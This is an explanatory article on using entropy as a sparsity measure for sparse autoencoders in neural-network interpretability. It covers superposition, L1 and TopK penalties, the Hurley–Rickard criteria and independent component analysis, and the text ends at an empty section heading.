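# Entropy-based sparsity penalties for finding interpretable features in neural network layers

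## What are sparsity penalties for, and what do they act on?

A sparsity penalty is a term in a training objective that increases with the number or size of the non-zero values in a solution. Such penalties are used in interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A layer of a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and a single number in that list often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore try to rewrite the list as a combination of a few parts that each mean something. Many combinations reproduce the list equally well, so researchers usually prefer those that use few parts. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is, is one way to define that preference exactly. Older and more common methods count the parts or add up their strengths.

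### What an MLP layer computes

Much of this work looks at transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of blocks. Inside each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the layer like this, leaving out bias terms:

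a = σ(W_K h)

MLP(h) = W_V a

Here h is the token's incoming vector. The matrix W_K stretches it into a longer one, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function σ then acts on each entry by itself. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Finally W_V brings the result back to the original length. The long vector a in the middle is the activation vector, and each of its entries is the activation of one neuron. (In many recent models the activations go through an extra gating step before W_V.)

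The output is a weighted sum, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the i-th column of W_V. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) therefore treats the layer as a kind of memory with one entry per neuron. Each neuron's row of W_K is a key, its activation depends on how well the incoming vector matches that key, and its column of W_V is the value it adds to the output.

A layer would be much easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect on a vector depends on the vector's direction relative to the neuron axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes features more likely to align with single neurons, but they also report that neurons that stand for one feature seem rare in large language models. Many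 neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues define it roughly as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. Below, we assume instead that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction.

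### Three features in two dimensions

If features are directions, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

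Elhage and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because they are seldom active at the same time.

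A smaller example is easier to check by hand. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two dimensions, as directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the two coordinates are two neurons, the first neuron rises with red and falls with green and blue, so it is polysemantic even though nothing is wrong with the three directions themselves. Because the directions overlap, projecting pure green onto the red direction gives −1/2 instead of 0. A ReLU can remove that error. But when red and green are both present at full strength, projecting onto either direction gives 1/2 instead of 1, which a ReLU can't correct. This cross-talk is usually called interference.

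A worse problem is that different colours can give the same vector, so the vector alone doesn't identify the colour. Dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, gives the vector (1/3, 0). So does a salmon colour with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. The three directions add up to zero, so adding an equal amount t of all three leaves the vector unchanged, and every code of the form (1/3 + t, t, t) fits it exactly.

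We can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that at most two of the colours are ever present. Then t has to be 0, and dark red is the only answer. But as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, the model can then no longer represent salmon and white, which need all three colours. If the input really had been salmon, we would still get a single answer, but it would be wrong. A decomposition based on sparsity can therefore only be as good as its assumption about the inputs.

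### Why the fit alone cannot choose

The same problem arises for a whole dataset. Collect the activation vectors for many tokens and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. In the notation of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), the aim is then to find two matrices such that

A ≈ SD

D is the dictionary, with one direction per row. S is the code, with one row per input giving the strength of each direction. A latent is a direction in D together with its column of strengths in S. It has a separate name from "feature" because it may not correspond to a feature of the network.

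Reconstruction error does very little to determine S and D. If D is the identity matrix and S is A itself, the fit is perfect, but the latents are just the original neurons. More generally, for any invertible matrix M of the right size, (SM)(M⁻¹D) = SD, so SM and M⁻¹D fit exactly as well as S and D, with different directions and strengths. When there are more latents than neurons, the code can also change while the dictionary stays the same, as in the colour example.

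*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains how sparsity removes most of this freedom. Suppose each input uses only one of two latents at right angles, so the rows of S are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation changes the rows to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The fit is identical, but every input now needs both latents, so a rule that favours few active latents picks out the original pair. If the inputs had used both latents densely from the start, a rotation would not have made the representation less sparse, and the rule could not have picked out the original pair.

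Some ambiguity remains. The order of the latents is arbitrary, and Zhao notes that, without further assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Scale is a more practical problem, because halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction makes the code look smaller without changing the product SD. Bricken and colleagues therefore give each direction a length of 1.

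### Counting and adding: L0 and L1

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. The code (0, 3, 0, 1) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4. A lower value of either measure means a sparser code.

L0 expresses the goal of using few parts more directly than L1, but it is awkward to train with. Training takes small steps in whatever direction lowers the loss, and L0 changes only when an entry reaches zero, so reducing a strength from 3 to 2.9 has no effect on it. Searching directly for the best set of latents is also infeasible at this size because the exact problem is NP-hard. L1 falls steadily as a strength shrinks, so researchers use it in place of L0.

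The blog post *Some additional SAE thoughts* discusses the objection that L1 is a poor stand-in because one latent at strength 5 has the same L1 as two latents whose strengths add up to 5, which leaves no incentive to use only one. Such ties arise only when the latents' directions coincide. If all directions have length 1, the L1 of a perfect reconstruction is at least the length of the vector, and equals it only if every latent in use points the same way as the vector. For example, reconstructing the vector (3, 3) from the two axes gives an L1 of 3 + 3 = 6, while using a single latent along the diagonal gives about 4.24. In the colour example, the L1 is 1/3 + 3t, which is lowest at t = 0, so minimising L1 also gives dark red.

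### Sparse autoencoders

The commonest tool for finding S and D is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a sparse code. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a code s, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

s = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d s + b

The columns of W_d are the directions, so they do the job of the rows of D. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times L1:

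loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The researcher sets λ by hand. The code stays dense and meanings stay mixed if λ is too small, while too large a value makes the SAE discard information it needs to rebuild x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

As a side effect, L1 pushes the strength of every active latent below its correct value, because the penalty grows with a latent's strength instead of depending only on whether the latent is active. Suppose a single latent accounts for x and its correct strength is 3. If the SAE gives it strength s, the loss is (3 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE therefore gives the latent a strength of 2.5.

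Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets all the others to zero:

s = TopK(W_e(x − b))

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Choosing k sets L0 directly, so there is no λ to tune and no penalty pulling activations towards zero. However, every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a key step in a proof. Gao and colleagues scaled the design to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, though they took these activations from the residual stream (the running vector that each block reads from and adds to), not from inside an MLP layer.

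In all of this work, the network under study is already trained, and the sparsity rule acts only on the code. Bricken and colleagues tried making the network itself sparse, going as far as models in which only one neuron fires at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with a toy case. Four equally common features, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Language models are trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron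 that responds to two features. SAEs train on squared error, which does not create the same problem.

### Entropy in bits

Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures the average surprise of an uncertain outcome. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so rare events carry more. The entropy is the average over all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

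H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. For a latent that fires on 10% of inputs, the surprise is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, when it fires and about 0.152 bits when it doesn't. Its entropy is the average surprise, 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.469 bits. If the firings are independent, good compression could shrink a record of which of 1,000 tokens activate the latent to about 469 bits. A latent that fires on 1% of inputs has an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

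That calculation ignores how strongly the latent fires. Entropy is defined on probabilities, but a code is a table of strengths, so computing its entropy requires converting the strengths to probabilities. There is more than one sensible way to do this, and the resulting entropies measure different things.

### A term in the loss, or a yardstick afterwards

This work uses measures of sparsity at two points, which are easy to confuse. L1 in the SAE above is part of the training loss. It shapes the decomposition during training, so it has to be quick to compute and smooth enough to optimize.

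The other use comes after training, when a researcher needs to choose among several decompositions of the same activations, made with different dictionary sizes or values of λ. A measure used only for this comparison doesn't have to be smooth or fast to compute. Gao and colleagues use L0 this way when they plot it against reconstruction error to compare types of SAE. In an early experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers used an L1 penalty to help produce the factorisations, then compared them using an entropy estimated from histograms of the entries in S and D. Showing that entropy is useful for comparing decompositions doesn't show that it would make a good penalty, or the reverse.

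The sparsest accurate decomposition is not always the best one. Gao and colleagues describe an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1, which could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing. L0 and L1 would miss its complexity because they are computed only from the code, and all of the complexity is in the dictionary.

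## What does entropy measure that a count or a sum of activations does not?

Entropy measures how evenly the active latents share an input's total activation. L0 depends only on how many latents are active and L1 only on their total, so neither changes when some activation moves from one active latent to another. Consider three possible codes for one input:

- (10, 0, 0, 0)
- (4, 3, 2, 1)
- (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5)

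All three codes have an L1 of 10. L0 is 1 for the first code and 4 for the other two, even though one latent has 40% of the total activation in the second code and the four active latents are equally active in the third. A TopK SAE fixes L0 at the same value for every input, so distinguishing between inputs requires another measure.

### From activations to probabilities

The usual way to turn activations into probabilities is to divide each one by the total. For a code z, the share of latent j and the per-input entropy are

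p_j = |z_j| / Σ|z|

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

where latents with a share of zero add nothing. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, explains the formula with an imaginary lottery. Draw one latent at random, with probability equal to its share, and H is the average surprise of the draw. Nothing in the network is random here, and the probabilities are just proportions.

The first code has an entropy of 0 bits, because the draw always gives the same latent. The second has 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits. The third has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

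Raising 2 to the power H converts entropy in bits to a count, which for a code is the effective number of active latents. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this count equals L0 multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which reaches 1 only when all the active entries are equal. The three codes have effective counts of 1, 3.6 and 4. The second has an L0 of 4, so its factor is 3.6/4 = 0.9.

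Doubling every activation doesn't change each one's share of the total, so the entropy H doesn't depend on scale. Halving the whole code and doubling the whole dictionary therefore lowers L1 without changing the entropy or the reconstruction. Rescaling a single latent can still lower the entropy, though. If we double the length of the second direction in a code (5, 5), the code becomes (5, 2.5) and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.92 with no change in the reconstruction. An entropy penalty therefore still needs directions of fixed length, just as L1 does.

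Independence from scale also has drawbacks. Four latents at 0.01 have the same entropy, 2 bits, as four latents at 2.5, although the first code may be only noise. If no latent is active, the shares are 0/0 and the entropy is undefined.

The shares can also be computed from squared entries, p_j = z_j²/Σz², as in an early measure for wavelets (a way of breaking signals into short waves) that Lopes mentions. With squares, the code (4, 3, 2, 1) has an entropy of 1.56 bits instead of 1.85. Squared shares make sense when the directions are at right angles, because the squares then add up to the squared length of the reconstruction, but the directions of an SAE with more latents than neurons can't all be at right angles. Two published entropies are comparable only if they use the same kind of share.

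### Rows and columns

Per-input entropy is computed across a row of the code, which holds the values of all the latents for one input. Per-latent entropy is computed down a column, which holds the values of one latent for all the inputs. The probabilities in per-latent entropy are how often the latent takes each value, such as 0 or 3. The example below shows both entropies for a small code.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D | Per-input entropy |
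|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Input 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 bit |
| Input 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Per-latent entropy | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | |

Latent A is always at 3. Because its value is perfectly predictable, its per-latent entropy is zero, even though it is never off. But A is also why the first three inputs each have 1 bit of per-input entropy. Without it, each would have a single active latent and an entropy of zero. A's activity would therefore be penalized under per-input entropy but not under per-latent entropy.

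The opposite happens in the lookup table described earlier, where every input has its own latent. Per-input entropy is always zero, but per-latent entropy is above zero because each latent is on for one input and off for the rest.

Per-latent entropy also requires a histogram, because real activations are continuous. Its value therefore depends on the bin width, unlike that of per-input entropy, which uses no bins. When the bins are already narrow, halving their width adds about 1 bit for the inputs on which the latent is active, or about 0.1 bits overall for a latent that is active 10% of the time.

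Papers that mention "entropy" and "sparsity" together may mean either of these. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) computes sparsity from the sizes of a signal's coefficients and entropy from a histogram of the signal's values, so its entropy is the per-latent kind. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a pooled version, taking a single entropy from the activation statistics of a whole SAE to estimate how many neurons the layer would need to avoid interference.

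### What the gradient does

To see how per-input entropy would act as a penalty, we need its gradient. Natural logarithms make the algebra shorter, and they only change the unit (1 bit is about 0.69 in natural units). Take positive activations with total Z = Σz. Putting p_i = z_i/Z into the definition gives

H = ln Z − (1/Z) Σ z_i ln z_i

Differentiating with respect to one activation z_j gives

∂H/∂z_j = 1/Z + (1/Z²) Σ z_i ln z_i − (ln z_j + 1)/Z

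The two 1/Z terms cancel. By the first equation, (1/Z) Σ z_i ln z_i is equal to ln Z − H, so what remains is

∂H/∂z_j = −(ln p_j + H)/Z

Training moves each activation against the gradient, so an activation grows if ln p_j is greater than −H, or equivalently if its share is greater than 1 divided by the effective number of active latents. For (4, 3, 2, 1) the threshold is a share of 1/3.6, or an activation of about 2.8. The gradients are −0.036, −0.008, 0.033 and 0.102, so the penalty pushes the 4 and the 3 up and the 2 and the 1 down. The products of each gradient and its activation sum to zero, so the penalty does not push on the overall scale of the code.

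As an activation approaches zero, ln p_j goes to minus infinity and the push towards zero grows without limit, so small activations get pushed all the way to zero. But the push grows slowly. An extra latent with a millionth of the total activation in (4, 3, 2, 1) would be pushed only about 12 times as strongly as the latent at 1.

The same property makes it hard for an inactive latent to become active. The added entropy always outweighs the improvement in the fit for a small enough first step away from zero, even if the latent would lower the total loss at full strength, so an early mistake about which latents to use can become permanent.

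When all the active latents are equal, every share is at the threshold and the gradient is zero. This is the point of highest entropy, so any small difference between the latents will grow. Which latent dominates may depend almost entirely on their starting values.

### Shrinkage

The gradient of L1 is 1 for every positive activation. This constant pull is why an activation of 3 came out as 2.5 in the earlier example, an effect called shrinkage. For any correct activation x, minimising (x − z)² + λ|z| gives z = x − λ/2 if x is greater than λ/2, and zero for a smaller positive x. Every latent that stays active shrinks by the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger fraction of their activation. With λ = 1, an activation of 10 becomes 9.5, an activation of 1 becomes 0.5, and an activation of 0.4 becomes 0.

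When only one latent is active, the entropy is zero at any activation strength, so an entropy penalty has no effect and the best fit is z = x. He and colleagues conclude that entropy eliminates the shrinkage bias of L1. I think this is true of the scale of the whole code, but not of each latent in it. Suppose two latents at right angles have correct activations of 4 and 2. With the squared error as before and an entropy weight of 5 (in natural units), the solution is about 4.11 and 1.74. L1 with λ = 1 gives 3.5 and 1.5. The correct ratio is 2, and both penalties raise it to more than 2.3. Entropy keeps the code at nearly its full size, but it still understates the weaker latent and also overstates the stronger one.

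### Ten active latents or two

Entropy and L0 can rank codes in opposite orders. Suppose one code has a latent with a share of 0.91 and nine others with 0.01 each. Its entropy is 0.72 bits, or 1.65 effective latents. A second code has two latents with equal shares, so its entropy is 1 bit, or 2 effective latents. The first code is sparser by entropy, even though its L0 is 10 and the second code's is 2.

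He and colleagues give a formula that shows where the 0.72 bits come from. If the weak latents have a combined share δ, the entropy is the sum of three terms:

- the uncertainty about whether the draw lands on a strong latent or a weak one, here 0.436 bits
- the entropy among the strong latents multiplied by 1 − δ, here zero because there is only one
- the entropy among the weak latents multiplied by δ, here 0.09 × log₂ 9, or 0.285 bits

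Which ranking is better depends on what the nine weak latents are. If they are noise, L0 exaggerates the complexity of the code. If they are faint but real features, explaining the input requires looking at all ten latents, and 1.65 is far too low. The shares alone are not enough to tell which is true, but one could set the nine to zero and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets or how much the network's output changes.

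He and colleagues also argue that a long tail of tiny entries hardly affects entropy, even in a very long vector, because it contributes at most δ times log₂ of the number of weak entries (plus the first term above). This holds when δ is close to zero. With 1% of the activation spread evenly over 100,000 latents, the effective number is still only 1.19. But spreading 9% over 100,000 latents instead of nine raises the entropy from 0.72 to 1.93 bits and the effective number from 1.65 to 3.8. Some SAEs have this many latents, so the tail's total must be small, not just each entry in it.

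### The L1/L2 ratio

L2 is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio L1/L2 has its minimum of 1 when a single latent is active and its maximum when all latents are equally active. If k latents are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is √k, so its square is another effective count of active latents.

Lopes shows that this count and the other two belong to one family:

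N_q = (Σ p_j^q)^(1/(1−q))

N_q equals L0 at q = 0, approaches the effective number from Shannon entropy as q approaches 1, and equals L1²/L2² at q = 2. Raising q gives weak latents less weight, so N_q falls or stays the same. The table compares these measures on the codes above, all scaled to an L1 of 10. The last column shows a logarithmic penalty, explained below.

| Code | L0 | 2^H | L1²/L2² | Σ ln(1 + z²) |
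|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.62 |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 4 | 3.60 | 3.33 | 7.44 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.92 |
| (9.1, and nine at 0.1) | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 | 4.52 |
| (5, 5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.52 |

Entropy and the ratio agree about all of these, but they can disagree. If one latent has a share of 0.75 and 25 others have 0.01 each, the ratio gives 1.8 effective latents, which is sparser than (5, 5), while entropy gives 3.9, which is less sparse. Choosing between them depends largely on how much the many small activations should count.

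Entropy and the L1/L2 ratio also behave similarly as penalties. *DeepHoyer* (2019) points out that L1 has its only minimum at the origin, while L1/L2 has minima all along the axes, where one entry is active at any strength. Like entropy, the ratio pushes strong latents up and weak ones down. For activations of (4, 3, 2, 1), the threshold between strong and weak is 3 for the ratio and 2.8 for entropy. The two penalties differ mainly near zero, where the ratio's push levels off at 1/L2 while entropy's keeps growing.

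The ratio is the basis of Hoyer's measure, which Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, used to control how sparse the factors of a matrix are. For a vector with n entries it is

(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Hoyer's sparsity measure runs from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single active entry. The code (4, 3, 2, 1) scores 0.17. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure because it ignores scale, but notes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. The same objection applies to entropy, since both depend on how unequal the entries are and neither requires any of them to be exactly zero.

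Researchers have applied the ratio to SAE-like models in both directions. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) computes it along the rows, so that each input uses fewer effective latents. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) computes a version of it down the columns, so that each latent is strong on a few inputs and weak on the rest. Dooms and Gauderis chose it because L1 pushes every activation towards zero, which can produce dead latents.

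The column version cannot replace per-latent entropy because it is low when a latent is selective, whereas per-latent entropy is low when a latent is predictable. Latent A in the earlier table is always at 3, so it has the lowest possible per-latent entropy but the worst possible L1/L2 ratio.

### The log penalty and the Gini index

The log penalty in the table above sums ln(1 + z²) over the latents. Its gradient, 2z/(1 + z²), is small for large activations, so strong latents shrink much less than they do under L1. The gradient is also small near zero, so the penalty has little effect on weak latents, and the code with nine latents at 0.1 gets a slightly lower penalty (4.52) than the code with a single active latent (4.62). *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) reports the same problem, that the log measure favours spreading among small entries. Using |z| in place of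 z² keeps the gradient large near zero. Both versions depend on scale, so shrinking the whole code lowers the penalty.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard's formula sorts the entries and weights each share by its position. An equivalent version is easier to compare with entropy. Rank the latents from strongest (1) to weakest (N), and let m be the average rank, weighted by share. Then

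Gini = 1 − (2m − 1)/N

For k equal latents, 2m − 1 equals k, so it is another effective count. For (4, 3, 2, 1), it is 3. It is 1.9 for the code with one dominant latent and nine weak ones, and 2 for (5, 5), so in this hard case the Gini index ranks the two codes in the same order as entropy, but by a narrow margin.

### The Hurley–Rickard criteria

With so many candidates, it would help to have some requirements that a measure of sparsity ought to meet. Hurley and Rickard test fifteen measures against six. Four of them go back to work on income inequality by the economist Hugh Dalton in 1920, and most of the names treat activation as money:

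- Robin Hood: moving activation from a stronger latent to a weaker one, without swapping their order, lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying every activation by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every activation lowers sparsity, unless they were all equal already.
- Cloning: joining a code to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one latent is strong enough, making it stronger raises sparsity.
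- Babies: adding a latent with zero activation raises sparsity.

Shannon entropy fails all six criteria in Hurley and Rickard's table, but this is weak evidence about the entropy in this section. They intend higher values to mean more sparsity, but their version, which uses squared shares, gives higher values to more even codes, so its sign is reversed. The failure on Scaling also seems to be a mistake, because squared shares don't change when every activation doubles.

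−H, computed from ordinary shares, meets four of the six criteria. It passes Robin Hood and Rising Tide because both make the shares more even, which raises H. It passes Scaling because the shares stay the same. It also passes Bill Gates, because Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that passes Robin Hood and Scaling does. It fails Cloning because copying the whole vector adds exactly 1 bit to H, and it fails Babies because an extra zero leaves H unchanged.

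| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (as a count of zeros) | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| L1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Log penalty | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| L1/L2 ratio | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shannon entropy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer's measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
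| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The row for the L1/L2 ratio also differs from Hurley and Rickard's table, where the ratio fails Rising Tide and Hoyer's measure passes. For codes of the same length, Hoyer's measure is a rescaled version of the ratio, so either both pass or both fail. On Hurley and Rickard's test case, where (1, 3, 5) becomes (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), both pass.

They recommend the Gini index because it is the only one of the fifteen to meet all six criteria. But a small change to entropy, log N − H, where N is the number of latents, also meets all six. Economists call it the Theil index. Since log N is constant for any one dictionary, this quantity and −H always rank that dictionary's codes in the same order. The Cloning and Babies criteria matter only when we compare dictionaries of different sizes.

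When the aim is to find interpretable features, it isn't clear that a sparsity measure should rise when zeros are added to a code, or stay the same when every entry is duplicated (a property called cloning). Adding four dead latents to a dictionary of four doesn't improve the decomposition, but it raises the Gini index of (4, 3, 2, 1) from 0.25 to 0.63 and Hoyer's measure from 0.17 to 0.55, while the entropy stays at 1.85 bits. Hurley and Rickard call cloning somewhat controversial, and *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls it not crucial. Pastor and colleagues even find that the Gini index fails it, because they use a slightly different normalisation. If every latent in a code had an equally active duplicate, a person trying to understand the input would have twice as many latents to read, and the effective number of active latents, which is computed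 from the entropy, would also double.

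## Why might low entropy reveal a layer's underlying features?

If a layer's features occur independently, an axis that mixes several of them is harder to predict than an axis that follows only one, so the axes with the lowest total entropy should be the features' own axes. This entropy is computed per latent, down the columns of a code. The argument is older than transformers and comes from research on how animals process sights and sounds.

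### Minimum-entropy codes

To learn whether an event predicts a reward, an animal needs to know how often the event normally happens as well as how often the two occur together, because a common event will often coincide with a reward by chance. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, point out that this is easy if the variables in the animal's sensory representation are independent, since the probability of any combination then follows from the probabilities of the single variables. For 20 on/off variables, the animal would need to learn only 20 numbers, whereas it might need more than a million if the variables were not independent.

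Barlow and colleagues suggested finding such a representation by minimising entropy. In *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) defines a minimum-entropy code as one that minimises the sum of its elements' entropies without losing information. Barlow and colleagues showed how to approximate one for keyboard characters by starting with a 7-bit code and repeatedly recoding its bits in pairs, triples and so on.

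This explains why independent variables would be useful to an animal, but not why they would match anything real. To explain that, we must also assume that the data came from independent features.

### The sum of the entropies

The mathematical part of the argument is short. For two latents a and b, the total correlation T measures how far their joint probabilities are from what independence would give:

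T = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Splitting the logarithm into three parts gives T = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b), where H(a, b) is the joint entropy, meaning the entropy of the pair taken as a single outcome. The same steps work for any number of latents:

H(s₁) + … + H(sₙ) = H(s₁, …, sₙ) + T

T is never negative. Atick sketches a proof based on the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. If we set x = P(a)P(b)/P(a, b) and average over the joint probabilities, the left side becomes −T (in natural units) and the right side is at most 1 − 1 = 0. T is zero only if x = 1 for every pair of values, which is the definition of independence.

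Written English has a large total correlation. According to Atick, letter frequencies alone give an entropy of 4.03 bits per letter, but Shannon's estimate, which accounted for the dependence between letters, was about 1.4 bits. The total correlation is the difference, about 2.6 bits per letter.

Rotating the axes of a layer doesn't change the joint entropy, because each activation vector maps to exactly one rotated vector with the same probability. The sum of the latents' individual entropies can therefore fall only if their total correlation T falls, so the rotation with the lowest sum has the most independent latents.

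### Two features, each active 10% of the time

For two independent features, A and B, that are each either off (0) or on (1), we can compare the features' own axes with axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| Outcome | Probability | Own axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A only | 0.09 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B only | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Both | 0.01 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

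Each latent is on 10% of the time, so its entropy along its own axis is 0.469 bits. The two entropies add up to 0.938 bits, which is also the joint entropy of the four outcomes, so T is zero.

The first rotated latent has three possible values, with probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and an entropy of 0.758 bits. The second also has three, with probabilities of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and an entropy of 0.860 bits. Their entropies sum to about 1.618 bits, but the joint entropy is still 0.938 bits, so the extra 0.680 bits are total correlation. The table shows this dependence, since the second latent is never at 0 when the first is at 0.71.

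Most other wrong angles give a higher total entropy than 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, some outcomes share a value, but at any other angle between 0 and 90 each latent has a different value for each outcome. Each latent then has the full joint entropy, and the total is 1.876 bits. Rotating just 1 degree from 0 doubles the total, and continuing to 2 degrees doesn't change it, so we can't use the change in the total to tell which way to turn. Real activations vary continuously, which makes the total change more gradually with the angle.

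### Independent component analysis

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) turned this idea into a general method. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the linear transformation that makes its outputs as independent as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, only removes correlations, and the directions it finds are always at right angles.

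*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains ICA with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA separates the voices without knowing the weights. Recovering a layer's features is the same problem if each neuron is a weighted sum of those features.

Sounds and activations are continuous, so ICA uses a continuous version of entropy, h. For outputs y = Wx, where W is an invertible matrix, the identity becomes

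T = Σ h(yᵢ) − h(x) − log₂ |det W|

The last term is the logarithm of the factor by which W changes volumes. It is zero for a rotation, but generally not for other matrices. In two dimensions, halving both outputs lowers the sum of their entropies by 2 bits without making them any more independent, and the last term cancels this change exactly. If we minimised the sum alone, we could lower it indefinitely by shrinking the outputs.

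ICA usually avoids this by first whitening the data, which means transforming it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. After that, only a rotation is left to find. For a layer of 512 neurons, this reduces the number of unknowns from 262,144 to 130,816.

There is also a geometric explanation for why the original features have the lowest entropy. Among variables with the same variance, a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable has the highest entropy. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Mixing features therefore raises entropy, and minimising entropy means looking for the least Gaussian directions.

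Kurtosis shows roughly how quickly a mixture of features approaches a Gaussian as more features are added. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a variable with a sharp peak and long tails. A feature that is on 10% of the time has a kurtosis of about 5.1. An equal mixture of two such features has half that, and an equal mixture of 100 has about 0.05. A neuron that mixed 100 of these features equally would therefore look almost Gaussian, even though every feature was sparse.

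### Sparse coding of natural images

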